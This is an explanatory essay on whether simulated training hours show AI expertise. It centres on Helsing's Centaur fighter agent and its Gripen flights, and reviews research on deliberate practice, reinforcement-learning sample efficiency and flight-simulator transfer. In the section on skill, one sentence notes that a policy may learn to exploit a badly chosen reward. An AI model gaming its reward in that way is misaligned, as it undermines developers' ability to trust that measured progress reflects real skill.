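# Simulated training hours and human expertise: what comparisons between AI systems and experts can show

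## What it means to say an AI has a million hours of experience

A simulated hour is one hour of activity inside a computer model of a task, measured in the model's time rather than real time. Developers of AI systems report these hours to show how much practice a system has had, and often compare them with the hours a human expert has spent on the real task. Waymo, the driverless-car company, publishes totals of miles driven in simulation, and developers of medical dialogue systems train them on consultations with simulated patients. A much-repeated comparison with human experts concerns Centaur, an AI system that flies fighter aircraft.

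Helsing, a German defence company founded in 2021, developed Centaur. At a press day in Munich in July 2025, Stephanie Lingemann, the head of its air business, told journalists that a fighter pilot takes three to seven years to train and that experienced pilots retire with around 5,000 flight hours. She said an AI pilot can reach a million flight hours in 72 hours, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025). She gave the *Financial Times* the same million-hour figure and, as ZME Science quoted her, concluded that "You can get to superhuman performance very quickly."

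A million simulated hours in 72 real hours is about 13,900 simulated hours per real hour, and equals 200 careers of 5,000 hours each. Neither number is implausible for a company with a large computing budget. What we can conclude about Centaur from them depends on how Helsing produces the simulated hours.

### How a simulator produces the hours

Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Training changes the policy, the rule the system uses to turn what it observes into actions. Centaur's policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first*, lists the policy's inputs as sensor data, the mission plan, the rules of engagement and tasks from commanders, and its outputs as steering, the engagement of targets and messages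 to other aircraft.

Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, worked with Helsing to put Centaur into the aircraft. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, described the task in a set of slides, *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025). Two aircraft with missiles fight beyond visual range, too far apart for the pilots to see each other. They must stay inside a fixed area, and each has the help of a radar surveillance aircraft outside that area.

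In rough outline, a training fight of this kind begins with the simulator placing the two aircraft and computing what their sensors would pick up. The policy uses those readings to choose an action, such as a turn, a climb or a shot. The simulator then computes where the aircraft and any missiles will be a moment later, and the cycle repeats until one side wins or time runs out. At the end, the policy receives a reward, which in a simple scheme (an illustration, not Helsing's own) is plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers in the network slightly, so that choices that tended to come before high rewards become more likely. The policy learns very little from a single fight, because one result can't reveal which of hundreds of choices mattered. It takes a great many fights for the useful choices to stand out, which is why the method needs so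 much practice.

Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice-president for AI, told reporters that engineers let Centaur compete against itself in a Gripen simulator, Sprenger reported. This is called self-play, in which a system practices against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves as the system does, and because no human takes part, the simulator can run faster than a person could follow.

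From there the total is a multiplication:

simulated hours = copies running at once × speed of each copy relative to real time × hours on the clock

Lingemann's figure requires the number of copies times their speed relative to real time to be about 13,900. A developer could run 13,900 copies in real time, or 1,390 copies at ten times that speed. Centaur played against itself in thousands of simultaneous runs, according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025). If there were 2,000 runs, each would have needed to go at about seven times real time. The total also depends on how the developer counts hours, because the same policy flies both aircraft in a self-play fight, and counting aircraft hours gives twice the total of counting hours of fighting.

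A million hours of experience is the combined experience of many copies of an agent, gathered in simulated fights that ran in parallel and used to train one policy. In the weekly routine that Nilsson described, Helsing trained one new agent over three or four days, gathered about 30 years of virtual time across many copies, and pooled all of it in a single version. Saab then tried that version in its own simulators and sent back what it had learned. The 72 hours cover only computer time. Helsing had been developing Centaur since 2023, and nearly five months passed between the formal start of the Gripen project on 1 January 2025 and the first flight.

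Training in a simulator takes computing time but avoids risking aircraft and crews, and Lingemann emphasized that nobody has to send pilots into danger. Engineers can also simulate decisive moments that real training flights leave out. Air forces do not let their crews fire live missiles at one another for practice, but a simulator can run the last seconds before a missile arrives as often as the engineers like. They can vary the surroundings too. Robert Fink, Helsing's chief technology officer, explained in September 2026 that users now enter the terrain, time of day and visibility they want, and software generates the scene without recordings of the real world, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*.

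Faster training also lets engineers correct faults sooner, because if they can train a new version every week, they can fix a fault in the next one. Self-play can also produce tactics that nobody taught the system. Army Recognition reported that Centaur developed unconventional engagement patterns in training, and that Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot, saw it feint a missile shot and then re-engage during a real flight.

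### One programme, several totals

Lingemann's million was one of several figures. In March 2025, before Centaur had flown in a Gripen, Nilsson told a London defence conference that the agent had trained for the equivalent of 1.2 million flight hours, according to an *Aviation Week* report excerpted by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in *Saab to Install AI on Gripen E Aircraft* (2025). Around the time of the first flights, Helsing put the total at more than 500,000 hours on its website, as GovConExec noted. On 10 June, Bordes told journalists that the agent had flown "around 50 years" of pilot time in a few hours. In a Helsing press release the next day (2025), he spoke of decades of experience in as little as 24 hours.

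The table converts each figure into hours in two ways, taking a year as either 8,760 hours of round-the-clock flying or the 200 hours assumed for a working pilot. The 200-hour assumption is reasonable because it would make Lingemann's 5,000 hours a 25-year career.

| Figure as stated | Reported by | Time on the clock | Hours, if a year is round-the-clock flying | Hours, if a year is 200 flight hours |
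|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million hours (March 2025) | AIAA | not stated | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| More than 500,000 hours (June 2025) | GovConExec | not stated | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Around 50 years (June 2025) | Felstead | a few hours | 438,000 | 10,000 |
| Decades (June 2025) | Helsing | as little as 24 hours | at least 175,000 | at least 4,000 |
| 1 million hours (July 2025) | Resilience Media | 72 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
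| About 30 years per version (October 2025) | Nilsson | 3 to 4 days | 263,000 | 6,000 |

These figures may well describe different training runs. Some seem to be totals for the whole programme, while others seem to cover only the hours used to train a single version. A running total cannot fall from 1.2 million hours in March to 500,000 in June, so either the two companies were counting different things or one of the numbers was out of date.

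The same number of hours can give very different impressions depending on the unit. Half a million hours is about 57 years of flying round the clock, or 2,500 pilot-years at 200 hours a year. Helsing probably uses the round-the-clock year. At Lingemann's rate the simulator produces some 333,000 hours a day, or 38 round-the-clock years, which fits Bordes's "decades" in 24 hours. The same hours come to nearly 1,700 pilot-years, far more than "decades" suggests. Yet Bordes described his 50 years as the equivalent of *pilot* years. Taken literally, that is two full careers, while 50 round-the-clock years would be nearly 90 careers. His wording made the claim smaller, which suggests he was speaking loosely more than trying to exaggerate.

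By November 2026, Saab had built its own agents and flown one in a Gripen E, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Nilsson was now saying that a one-hour simulated training flight on a new Swedish computing system could yield the equivalent of a billion hours of human flying, UA.News reports in *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*. That is 72,000 times Lingemann's rate. Saab's own announcement mentioned only millions of simulated flight hours, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E*. The billion-hour figure mainly measures computing capacity, since a machine twice as large would double it whether or not the resulting policy flew any better.

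### The flights over the Baltic

Centaur has also flown a real fighter. It controlled a Gripen E during three flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot aboard who could take back control at any time. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human crew.

The fullest account of the flights is TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft using data from its sensors and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. The team started the engagements from different distances, speeds and angles, and in some it cut off command-and-control data to see how the agent performed. According to Army Recognition, Wandt, who flew one of the sorties, reported that the software behaved predictably and used the aircraft's full range of manoeuvre without exceeding its limits or causing a disconnect.

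The aircraft was a standard production Gripen in civil airspace. Saab could do this because the Gripen E separates its flight-control software from its mission software, so engineers can change the mission software without recertifying the aircraft.

The three flights are solid evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real jet, with real sensors and a real opponent. But they are a small amount of evidence, because all three used one kind of scenario and the published account comes from the two companies that built the system. The flights also don't quite count as operational hours, meaning hours of doing the real task in its real setting with real consequences, because a computer decided whether each missile hit and nobody was actually shot down.

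### Practice, skill and readiness

In Helsing's press release, Bordes went within two sentences from decades of virtual experience to "mission-ready AI systems" and then to "human-level capabilities". These are separate claims about how much the system practiced, how ready it is for real operations, and how skilled it is. A million hours is evidence for the first claim, but the other two need separate evidence.

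The amount of practice is the easiest to establish. The developer has the simulator's logs, and anyone who knew the number of copies, their speed and the rule for counting hours could reproduce the total.

Skill has to be judged by results rather than training hours, because the hours keep accumulating even if a policy stops improving a tenth of the way through its training or learns to exploit a badly chosen reward. The most informative figure on Centaur's skill is therefore its record against human pilots, which the companies publicised much less. On a slide that asked who had won, Nilsson answered "50/50…in May", and left open how the contest would go after "150 years of more training". The figure is rough and comes without a number of engagements. But by Helsing's own count, the agent had by then flown the equivalent of a hundred human careers, and it was level with pilots who had at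 most one career each. If both numbers are roughly right, Centaur gained far less skill from each simulated hour than pilots did from each hour they logged. Centaur may have pulled ahead since then, as it beat two former military pilots several times in a simulator in September 2026.

Readiness depends on how a system performs outside its training conditions. The main technical worry is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained in and those it meets in use. An enemy may jam the radar in a way no engineer modelled, or fire a missile whose performance Helsing had to guess. More hours in the same simulator do not remove the problem, because they all rely on the same guess.

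The developers have been more cautious about readiness than the word "mission-ready" suggests. According to Mediafax's report on her *Financial Times* interview, Lingemann expected air forces to adopt the software in real situations within years, probably before 2030. Saab called the combination of Gripen E and Centaur ready for the market, but only for "mature" customers, since it would need further development, according to Sprenger. In November 2026, after his company had flown its own agents, Nilsson said the harder question was how to turn that success into a dependable capability that keeps learning and stays relevant over time, in remarks carried by Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*.

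## What an hour of practice measures in a person and in a machine

Lingemann compared a million simulated hours with a fighter pilot's 5,000, using hours as a common unit. This is sensible when comparing people. Aviation authorities require a minimum number of flight hours for a licence, and employers ask for years of experience, though neither equates time with skill. A logbook is easy to keep and check, whereas a direct test is expensive and covers only a few situations. An examiner can watch a pilot land in one crosswind on one afternoon, but a pilot with a thousand logged hours has probably also met ice, a failed radio and a diversion at night.

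A pilot's logged hours also reflect selection. A pilot with 5,000 hours has passed examinations, satisfied instructors and avoided serious accidents, and some of those who flew badly left long before that point. Part of what an employer learns from the number therefore comes from this selection rather than from practice. An AI system's simulated training hours accumulate without such selection.

### How well hours predict skill in people

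The best-known evidence on practice comes from violinists. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten students at a music academy in West Berlin. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the instrument. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420. The psychologists concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among elite players.

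Deliberate practice is training designed to improve performance, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and the chance to try again. An hour spent playing the violin doesn't necessarily qualify, and routine work does not. The 1993 violin study cites typesetters who were still performing far below their potential after about ten years in the job. They improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once their employer paid a bonus for better performance. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* later turned the violin study into a rule that 10,000 hours make an expert. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reject the rule in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. They see no evidence that any fixed number of hours makes an expert, and Ericsson thought 25,000 hours was a better estimate for winning an international piano competition.

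Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies to measure how well accumulated practice predicts skill across fields. They report the share of variance in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between hours and performance. At 100%, hours would predict a person's skill exactly, and at 0% they would not help predict it. The team later corrected its percentages, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give the new ones in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

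| Field | Variance explained, as published in 2014 | Variance explained, corrected | Results pooled in 2014 | People in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 | 321 |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 157 | 11,135 |

If hours of practice explain 14% of the variance in skill, guessing people's skill from their hours will typically be off by only about 7% less than guessing the average for everybody (√(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.93).

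The row for professions looks the most relevant to pilots but has the least evidence, with only seven results from computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance sales. The comparison of predictable and unpredictable tasks draws on the whole set of studies. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. Practice explained only 5% of the variance where people logged it as they went, compared with 20% where researchers interviewed them about their past. So a simulator's exact log of hours is no reason to trust those hours more as a measure of skill.

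Ericsson and Harwell object that the meta-analysis counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. In the studies that met their own criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had once cited as support. The evidence from the violin study has also weakened. In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 students and with interviewers who did not know which group each student belonged to. By age 18, the best violinists had practised for an average of 8,224 hours and the good ones for 9,844, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the least accomplished group had clearly practised less, with an average of 4,558 hours.

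Hours of practice are a poor unit of measurement whichever side of this dispute is right. Ericsson finds a strong link between practice and performance by excluding most of the hours a logbook would contain. Even in chess, where every player faces the same rules, members of one Buenos Aires club reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach master level.

Practice still matters. Hambrick and colleagues stress that training can improve a person enormously, even if hours are a poor guide to which of two people is better. The minimum hours for a pilot's license assume only that people improve with training, since hardly anyone flies safely after five hours. Ranking an AI pilot above a human pilot by their hours assumes that hours predict who is better, and they do that only moderately well even for two violinists at the same school.

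### Regular environments and honest feedback

Experience produces real expertise in some jobs and only confidence in others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of experts and Gary Klein, also a psychologist, on their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed on what makes the difference. Expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back. Long-range political forecasters deal with events too irregular to offer such cues, and experienced ones did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In both jobs, how confident the expert feels is a poor guide to whether the judgment is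 right.

By these standards a simulator is an excellent place to learn, because the same rules govern every fight and the result arrives within minutes. Real air combat is far worse, since most fighter pilots seldom or never fire at an enemy and so rarely find out whether their judgement was right. This is a serious argument for simulated practice, and one reason air forces train their own pilots in simulators.

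A learner trained in a simulator picks up the simulator's regularities, whether or not they hold in the real world. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out and his predictions kept coming true. A simulator built on a wrong guess about an enemy missile can similarly reward the wrong manoeuvre.

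How closely simulated practice matches the real task depends on the task. A chess program that practises on a simulated board is playing real chess, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out, whereas a program in a simulated car is solving a different and probably easier problem than driving. By 2021 Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, a thousand times its 20 million miles on real roads, and it needed the real miles to check and improve the simulator.

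Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors can be expert with figures such as unpaid invoices and much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. A single total of hours doesn't show this unevenness in people or machines. Centaur's published flights covered one kind of fight, and a million hours of that fight would not show whether it could fly in close formation or escort a damaged aircraft home.

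### How much machines learn from an hour

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. For years machines were very bad at this. The standard example, from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016), is DQN, a reinforcement-learning program that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It played each game for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as much experience as the professional gamer it was compared with, who had about two hours of practice on each. DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the games.

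After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of the professional's result on Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Two of the paper's authors tried the game themselves after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 15 to 20 minutes of practice, their scores matched or beat the professional's average.

That comparison is now out of date. Researchers have since adopted a test that allows a program 100,000 actions, or roughly two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero was the first to beat the human player on both the mean and the median score under that limit. Its median was 1.16 times the human score, and it beat the human on 14 of the 26 games. DQN, with 500 times as much data, had a median of 0.96 on the same games. *EfficientZero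 V2* (2024) reports a median of 1.29.

Newer work has brought simpler programs close to the same level. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested programs that learn to act without first learning a model of the game. Their best program reached 0.96 of human performance after two hours, averaged over the middle half of its results. They had rejected a setting that would probably have raised the score, because it needed too much computing. The test leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, so the 500-fold gap has closed only on a favorable selection of games.

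Some of these methods also make an hour of practice harder to define. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that a program with a world model uses its two hours of real play to learn how the game responds, then does its trial and error inside that learned copy of the game. Its developer could truthfully report two hours of experience, or a vastly larger number by counting the practice inside the copy. Even DQN went back over each stored frame about eight more times on average, and the figure of 924 hours doesn't include that repetition.

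The fastest machine learners of new games are now language models that write out their reasoning before they act. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people who had learned the same games in a brain scanner. The games were small video games whose rules the player has to discover. The models typically needed about as many steps as the people to win a level for the first time, while reinforcement-learning programs that started from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of the levels, the best language model 65%, and a later version of DQN 28%.

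Machines already need fewer actions than people on some puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets unfamiliar game-like tasks and compares the number of actions a player uses with a baseline from people attempting the tasks for the first time. One version of a system described in *Tycho* (2026) used 57% as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed, though this figure excludes the levels where it got stuck.

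### More hours, therefore more expertise?

The argument behind the million-hour comparison has three premises. The first is that the system has a million hours of practice at air combat. The second is that hours of practice build skill in a machine much as they do in a person, and the third is that an hour in the simulator is worth about as much as an hour in the aircraft. The conclusion is that the system is more expert than a pilot with 5,000 hours.

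The hour counts are easy to accept. Comparing them may even overstate the pilot's combat practice, because much of a 5,000-hour career goes on take-offs, transit and landings, while a simulator can fill every hour with fighting.

Hours do not build skill in a machine as they do in a person, but the argument can survive a weaker version of that claim. If skill grew in proportion to hours, a machine with 200 times the pilot's hours could learn 200 times more slowly and still match the pilot. But DQN had almost 500 times the human player's hours and still fell short of human level on 20 of its 49 games, so hours of practice predicted the better player only a little more reliably than chance.

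A large number of training hours can be a sign of slow learning. Engineers keep training a system because it is not yet good enough, so of two equally skilled systems, the one with more hours is the slower learner. *PlayTrain* (2026) reports results for two standard reinforcement-learning methods on games that people had also played. One method reached the average human score on a flying game after a million steps. On a different game, only the other method reached the human average, and it took 81 million steps. By that measure the two systems were equally expert, and the extra 80 million steps reflect a harder game, a less suitable method, or both.

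Whether a simulated hour is worth a real one depends on the simulator and the task. The total number of hours can't show this, so it doesn't support the conclusion about expertise.

### What people and machines bring to the first hour

All these comparisons give the human too much credit if they count only hours of practice, such as the two hours spent on Frostbite. Evolution has equipped people to see objects and to expect them to move in certain ways, and an adult has spent decades learning that water is cold, that birds can be a nuisance and that games have goals. Lake and colleagues think this kind of knowledge explains why people grasp the game within minutes, and they note that the professional had probably played similar games before.

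The complaint is right that practice hours leave out the rest of a person's experience. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, while DQN's training on all 49 games comes to about 45,000, so by this count the person has more experience. But the person's hours also help with driving, cooking and every other game, whereas DQN started from scratch on each game. In the million-hour comparison, the machine still has more hours. A 45-year-old pilot has been awake for about 263,000 hours, so counting the pilot's whole waking life reduces the machine's lead from 200-fold to about fourfold. Evolution's contribution cannot be measured in hours.

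The same complaint applies to the newest machines. The language models in Botos and colleagues' study learned each game quickly, with no training on that game, but they had already trained on an enormous body of text. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, describe current models as learning from vast amounts of data that people generated. If such a model had trained on ten trillion words, a round number for illustration, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 million hours to read them. Comparing a model's few hundred steps in a new game with a person's few hundred steps therefore leaves out most of what each knew beforehand.

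An hour of childhood, an hour's worth of text and an hour of simulated flying teach different things, so even a full count of hours on both sides would not make the comparison sound. Prior knowledge matters even between learners that look equally quick. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, or scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, or succeeding and failing in similar ways. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with AI agents over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. After a bad round, the students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time and the agents 22%. The students changed strategy more often, while the agents tended to repeat one that worked tolerably well. The agents did better in games that needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

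### What the count is good for

An hour count is still useful within a single project. If a developer states what one simulated hour costs to run, the hour count can be used to estimate a good part of the training bill, but not all of it, because programs also differ in how much computing they use to learn from each hour. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised their score from 0.84 to 0.96 on the same two hours of play per game by using about eight times the computing. The extra computing is worthwhile when the hours involve real patients or real aircraft, but often not when the simulator is cheap to run.

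The count of training hours is most informative as the horizontal axis of a learning curve for one system in one simulator. Lake and colleagues give such a curve for an improved version of DQN on Frostbite. The system reached 19% of the professional's score after 116 hours, 46% after 231 and 83% by the end of its training. It gained about 23 percentage points per hundred hours between 116 and 231 hours, and about five per hundred after that. A reader can use numbers like these to judge whether more training would be worth paying for. Helsing could publish the equivalent for Centaur by giving its win rate against one fixed opponent after 250,000, 500,000 and a million hours.

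## How many real hours a simulator hour can replace

Researchers have measured what a simulator hour is worth to student pilots since the 1940s. They train one group of students entirely in aircraft and give another group some simulator time as well. Both groups train to the same standard, and the researchers compare the aircraft hours each group needed. The transfer effectiveness ratio expresses the result as real hours saved per simulator hour:

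transfer effectiveness ratio = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

*Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for researchers, gives the example of students who need 10 hours in the aircraft without a simulator, but only 5 after 5 hours in one. The ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours spent is 1. A simpler measure is the percentage of aircraft hours saved, here 50%. It would still be 50% if the students had spent 500 hours in the simulator to save the same 5 aircraft hours, but the ratio would fall to 0.01.

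The ratio can be cumulative or incremental. The cumulative ratio is the total real hours saved divided by the total simulator hours. The incremental ratio is the extra real hours saved by the latest block of simulator time, divided by the number of hours in that block. If early simulator hours save more real time than later ones, the incremental ratio falls faster than the cumulative one.

### Eleven hours in a 1970s trainer

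Povenmire and Roscoe measured both ratios at the University of Illinois in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside their lessons in a Piper Cherokee. They recorded how many hours each student had flown by the time the student passed the final flight check.

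| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours to pass | Total aircraft hours saved | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three trainer hours saved more than an hour and a half in the air. One likely reason is that an instructor can stop a simulator, correct a mistake and repeat the manoeuvre at once, as *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) describes. Each of the last four trainer hours saved only about ten minutes. At the time, an hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft, so another trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 aircraft hours. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the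 fourth and fifth trainer hours.

The last block of four trainer hours saved 42% as much flying time as the block before it. If that ratio held for every further block, the total saving would level off at about 8 aircraft hours. A student who spent a million hours in this trainer would still need about 37 hours in the aircraft, and the average trainer hour would have saved about three hundredths of a second of flying. Three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but we can expect it to flatten because more practice saves no flying time once students have learned what they can learn in a trainer.

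The experiment has serious limits. The GAT-1 was primitive by today's standards and often broke down. The averages cover only the 46 students who passed and leave out 19 who failed. The pass rate was 93% in the three-hour group and 59% in the eleven-hour group. That difference could be due to chance, but excluding more slow learners from one group would make that group's average look faster than it was.

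The rules of the course may also have produced part of the saving. The school normally capped combined aircraft and trainer time at 50 hours, so the four groups could fly up to 50, 47, 43 and 39 hours. The slowest successful students in those groups flew 53.7, 47.5, 43.3 and 41.6 hours. These times are close enough to the limits to suggest that some students took the test because their hours were running out, whatever their skill. Povenmire and Roscoe recognised a similar effect at the end of the semester, when slow learners took and passed the test.

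They therefore also measured proficiency by fitting a straight line to each student's scores on successive check flights and estimating when it crossed the passing standard. The group averages came out almost the same, from 44.5 hours with no trainer time to 37.3 with eleven hours. But individual students varied so much that differences of this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

So there is little reason to trust the exact ratios, but other sources support the falling curve. Cross calls the pattern well established in *Training Effectiveness Assessment*, a talk on the US Army's helicopter simulators. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020) describe an earlier review of military studies in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*. In some of those studies, performance improved for about 25 simulated missions and then levelled off.

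### Simulators that replace the aircraft

Airline training offers the best evidence that simulator hours can replace real ones at a high rate. According to Williges and colleagues, Trans World Airlines and American Airlines both reported in 1969 that experienced pilots could reach the standard for a type rating (the qualification to fly a particular model of aircraft) entirely in a simulator. Both airlines also reported that performance in the simulator accurately predicted performance in the aircraft.

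Regulators accepted simulator time in place of flying time in steps. An early US rule let captains do parts of their proficiency check in a simulator if they also made two landings in the aircraft, and a 1980 amendment laid the basis for wider use of advanced simulators, according to the Federal Register (1996). An experienced jet pilot can now take the whole flying test for a new type in a full-flight simulator, under *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. One way to count as experienced is to have 2,000 flight hours, with at least 500 of them in turbine-powered aeroplanes of the same class. Before acting as captain on the new type, pilots who meet none of the experience conditions must either fly a take-off, an instrument approach, a missed approach and a landing in a real aircraft, or fly the type for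 25 hours under supervision.

Beginners get far less credit for simulator time. A private pilot certificate normally requires 40 flight hours, and eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* allows only 2.5 of them in a simulator, or 5 at a certified training centre. The instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud, requires 40 hours of instrument time, and eCFR allows up to 20 of those in a simulator, or 30 at a certified centre. Under each rule, a simulator hour counts as much as a real one up to the limit and for nothing after it, which is a crude version of the falling curve.

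The training industry wants higher limits. In April 2026 it proposed letting a new class of more realistic training device supply up to half the flight training for a private certificate at certified pilot schools and up to 60% for an instrument rating, according to Redbird's *What the Part 141 Modernization Report Could Mean for Flight Simulators* (2026). Redbird makes simulators and would benefit from the change, but it stresses that the proposal is not a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, invited public comments on the proposal in its *Request for Comment on the Part 141 Modernization Industry Recommendations Report* (2026).

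Nursing schools have tested replacing a larger share of beginners' real hours with simulation. In 2014 the US National Council of State Boards of Nursing published a study of ten nursing programmes that randomly assigned students to spend up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their clinical hours in simulation. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in nursing knowledge, clinical competence or pass rates in the licensing exam. Since simulation replaced clinical hours one for one, the similar results suggest that a simulator hour can replace about one clinical hour, even when half the hours are simulated. However, no group had its clinical hours halved without simulation to replace them, so it's hard to tell how much the simulation taught and how many of the clinical hours students could have skipped.

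### Why the exchange rate varies

A single ratio for a whole course hides large differences between tasks. *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006) compared 18 beginners who trained only in aircraft with 20 who did 60% of their training in a simulator. The simulator had a real Cessna cockpit and a wide outside view, but did not move. The simulator group had to perform each task to the official standard in the simulator before trying it in the air. The researchers counted attempts instead of hours, so a ratio of 1 means each simulated attempt saved a real one.

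| Task | Real attempts needed, aircraft only | Real attempts needed, with simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the traffic pattern around an airport | 11.7 | 4.0 | 2.19 |
| Normal landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
| Starting the engine | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Steep turn | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| Recovering from a power-off stall | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Steady descent on instruments | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
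| Diverting to another airport | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The industry's 2026 proposal cites this experiment because 33 of its 34 tasks had a positive ratio, but the saving was statistically significant for only 18 of them. Some low ratios are weak evidence about the simulator because the task was quick to learn without it. For example, students who had never used the simulator needed only 1.5 attempts to learn a diversion. Since the minimum is one attempt, the simulator could save at most half an attempt.

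Transfer also depends on what the simulator reproduces well. Macchiarella and colleagues note that transfer was usually high for tasks near the airport, where the simulated scenery was detailed. It was lower for manoeuvres that students fly by reference to the ground at low altitude, where the satellite images blurred. But more realism does not always improve training. Williges and colleagues describe a comparison between a cockpit trainer that cost over $100,000 and a plywood mock-up with photographs of the instruments that cost less than $100. Students learned cockpit procedures just as well on the mock-up, because they mostly had to learn where things were and in what order to use them.

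Prior knowledge also matters, and it probably explains much of the gap between the rules for beginners and those for airline pilots. A captain changing from one jet to another already knows how an aircraft responds to the controls and the wind, and needs to learn a new cockpit and new procedures, which a good simulator copies closely. Beginners have to learn all of it. In the 2006 experiment, simulator practice saved them almost no attempts on most of the basic instrument tasks. Macchiarella and colleagues suspect that the simulator did not reproduce the complicated air currents of real flight, which more experienced pilots already know.

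Ratios can differ even for the same machine. When Povenmire and Roscoe first tested the GAT-1 in 1969, eleven hours in it saved 11 aircraft hours. In the later experiment, eleven hours saved 7.5. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost their enthusiasm for a trainer that kept breaking down.

Cross suggests putting experts from the real task into the simulator as a cheap check before anyone pays for a full transfer experiment. If they perform badly there, the simulator probably requires different skills. He describes a test in which 15 highly experienced instructors tried emergency landings in a simulator of the AH-1, an attack helicopter. Most were very good at a standard autorotation (a landing without engine power) in the real helicopter. In the simulator, none scored above 1 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 1 meant clearly unacceptable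 flying such as a crash. All 15 complained that the picture blurred near the ground.

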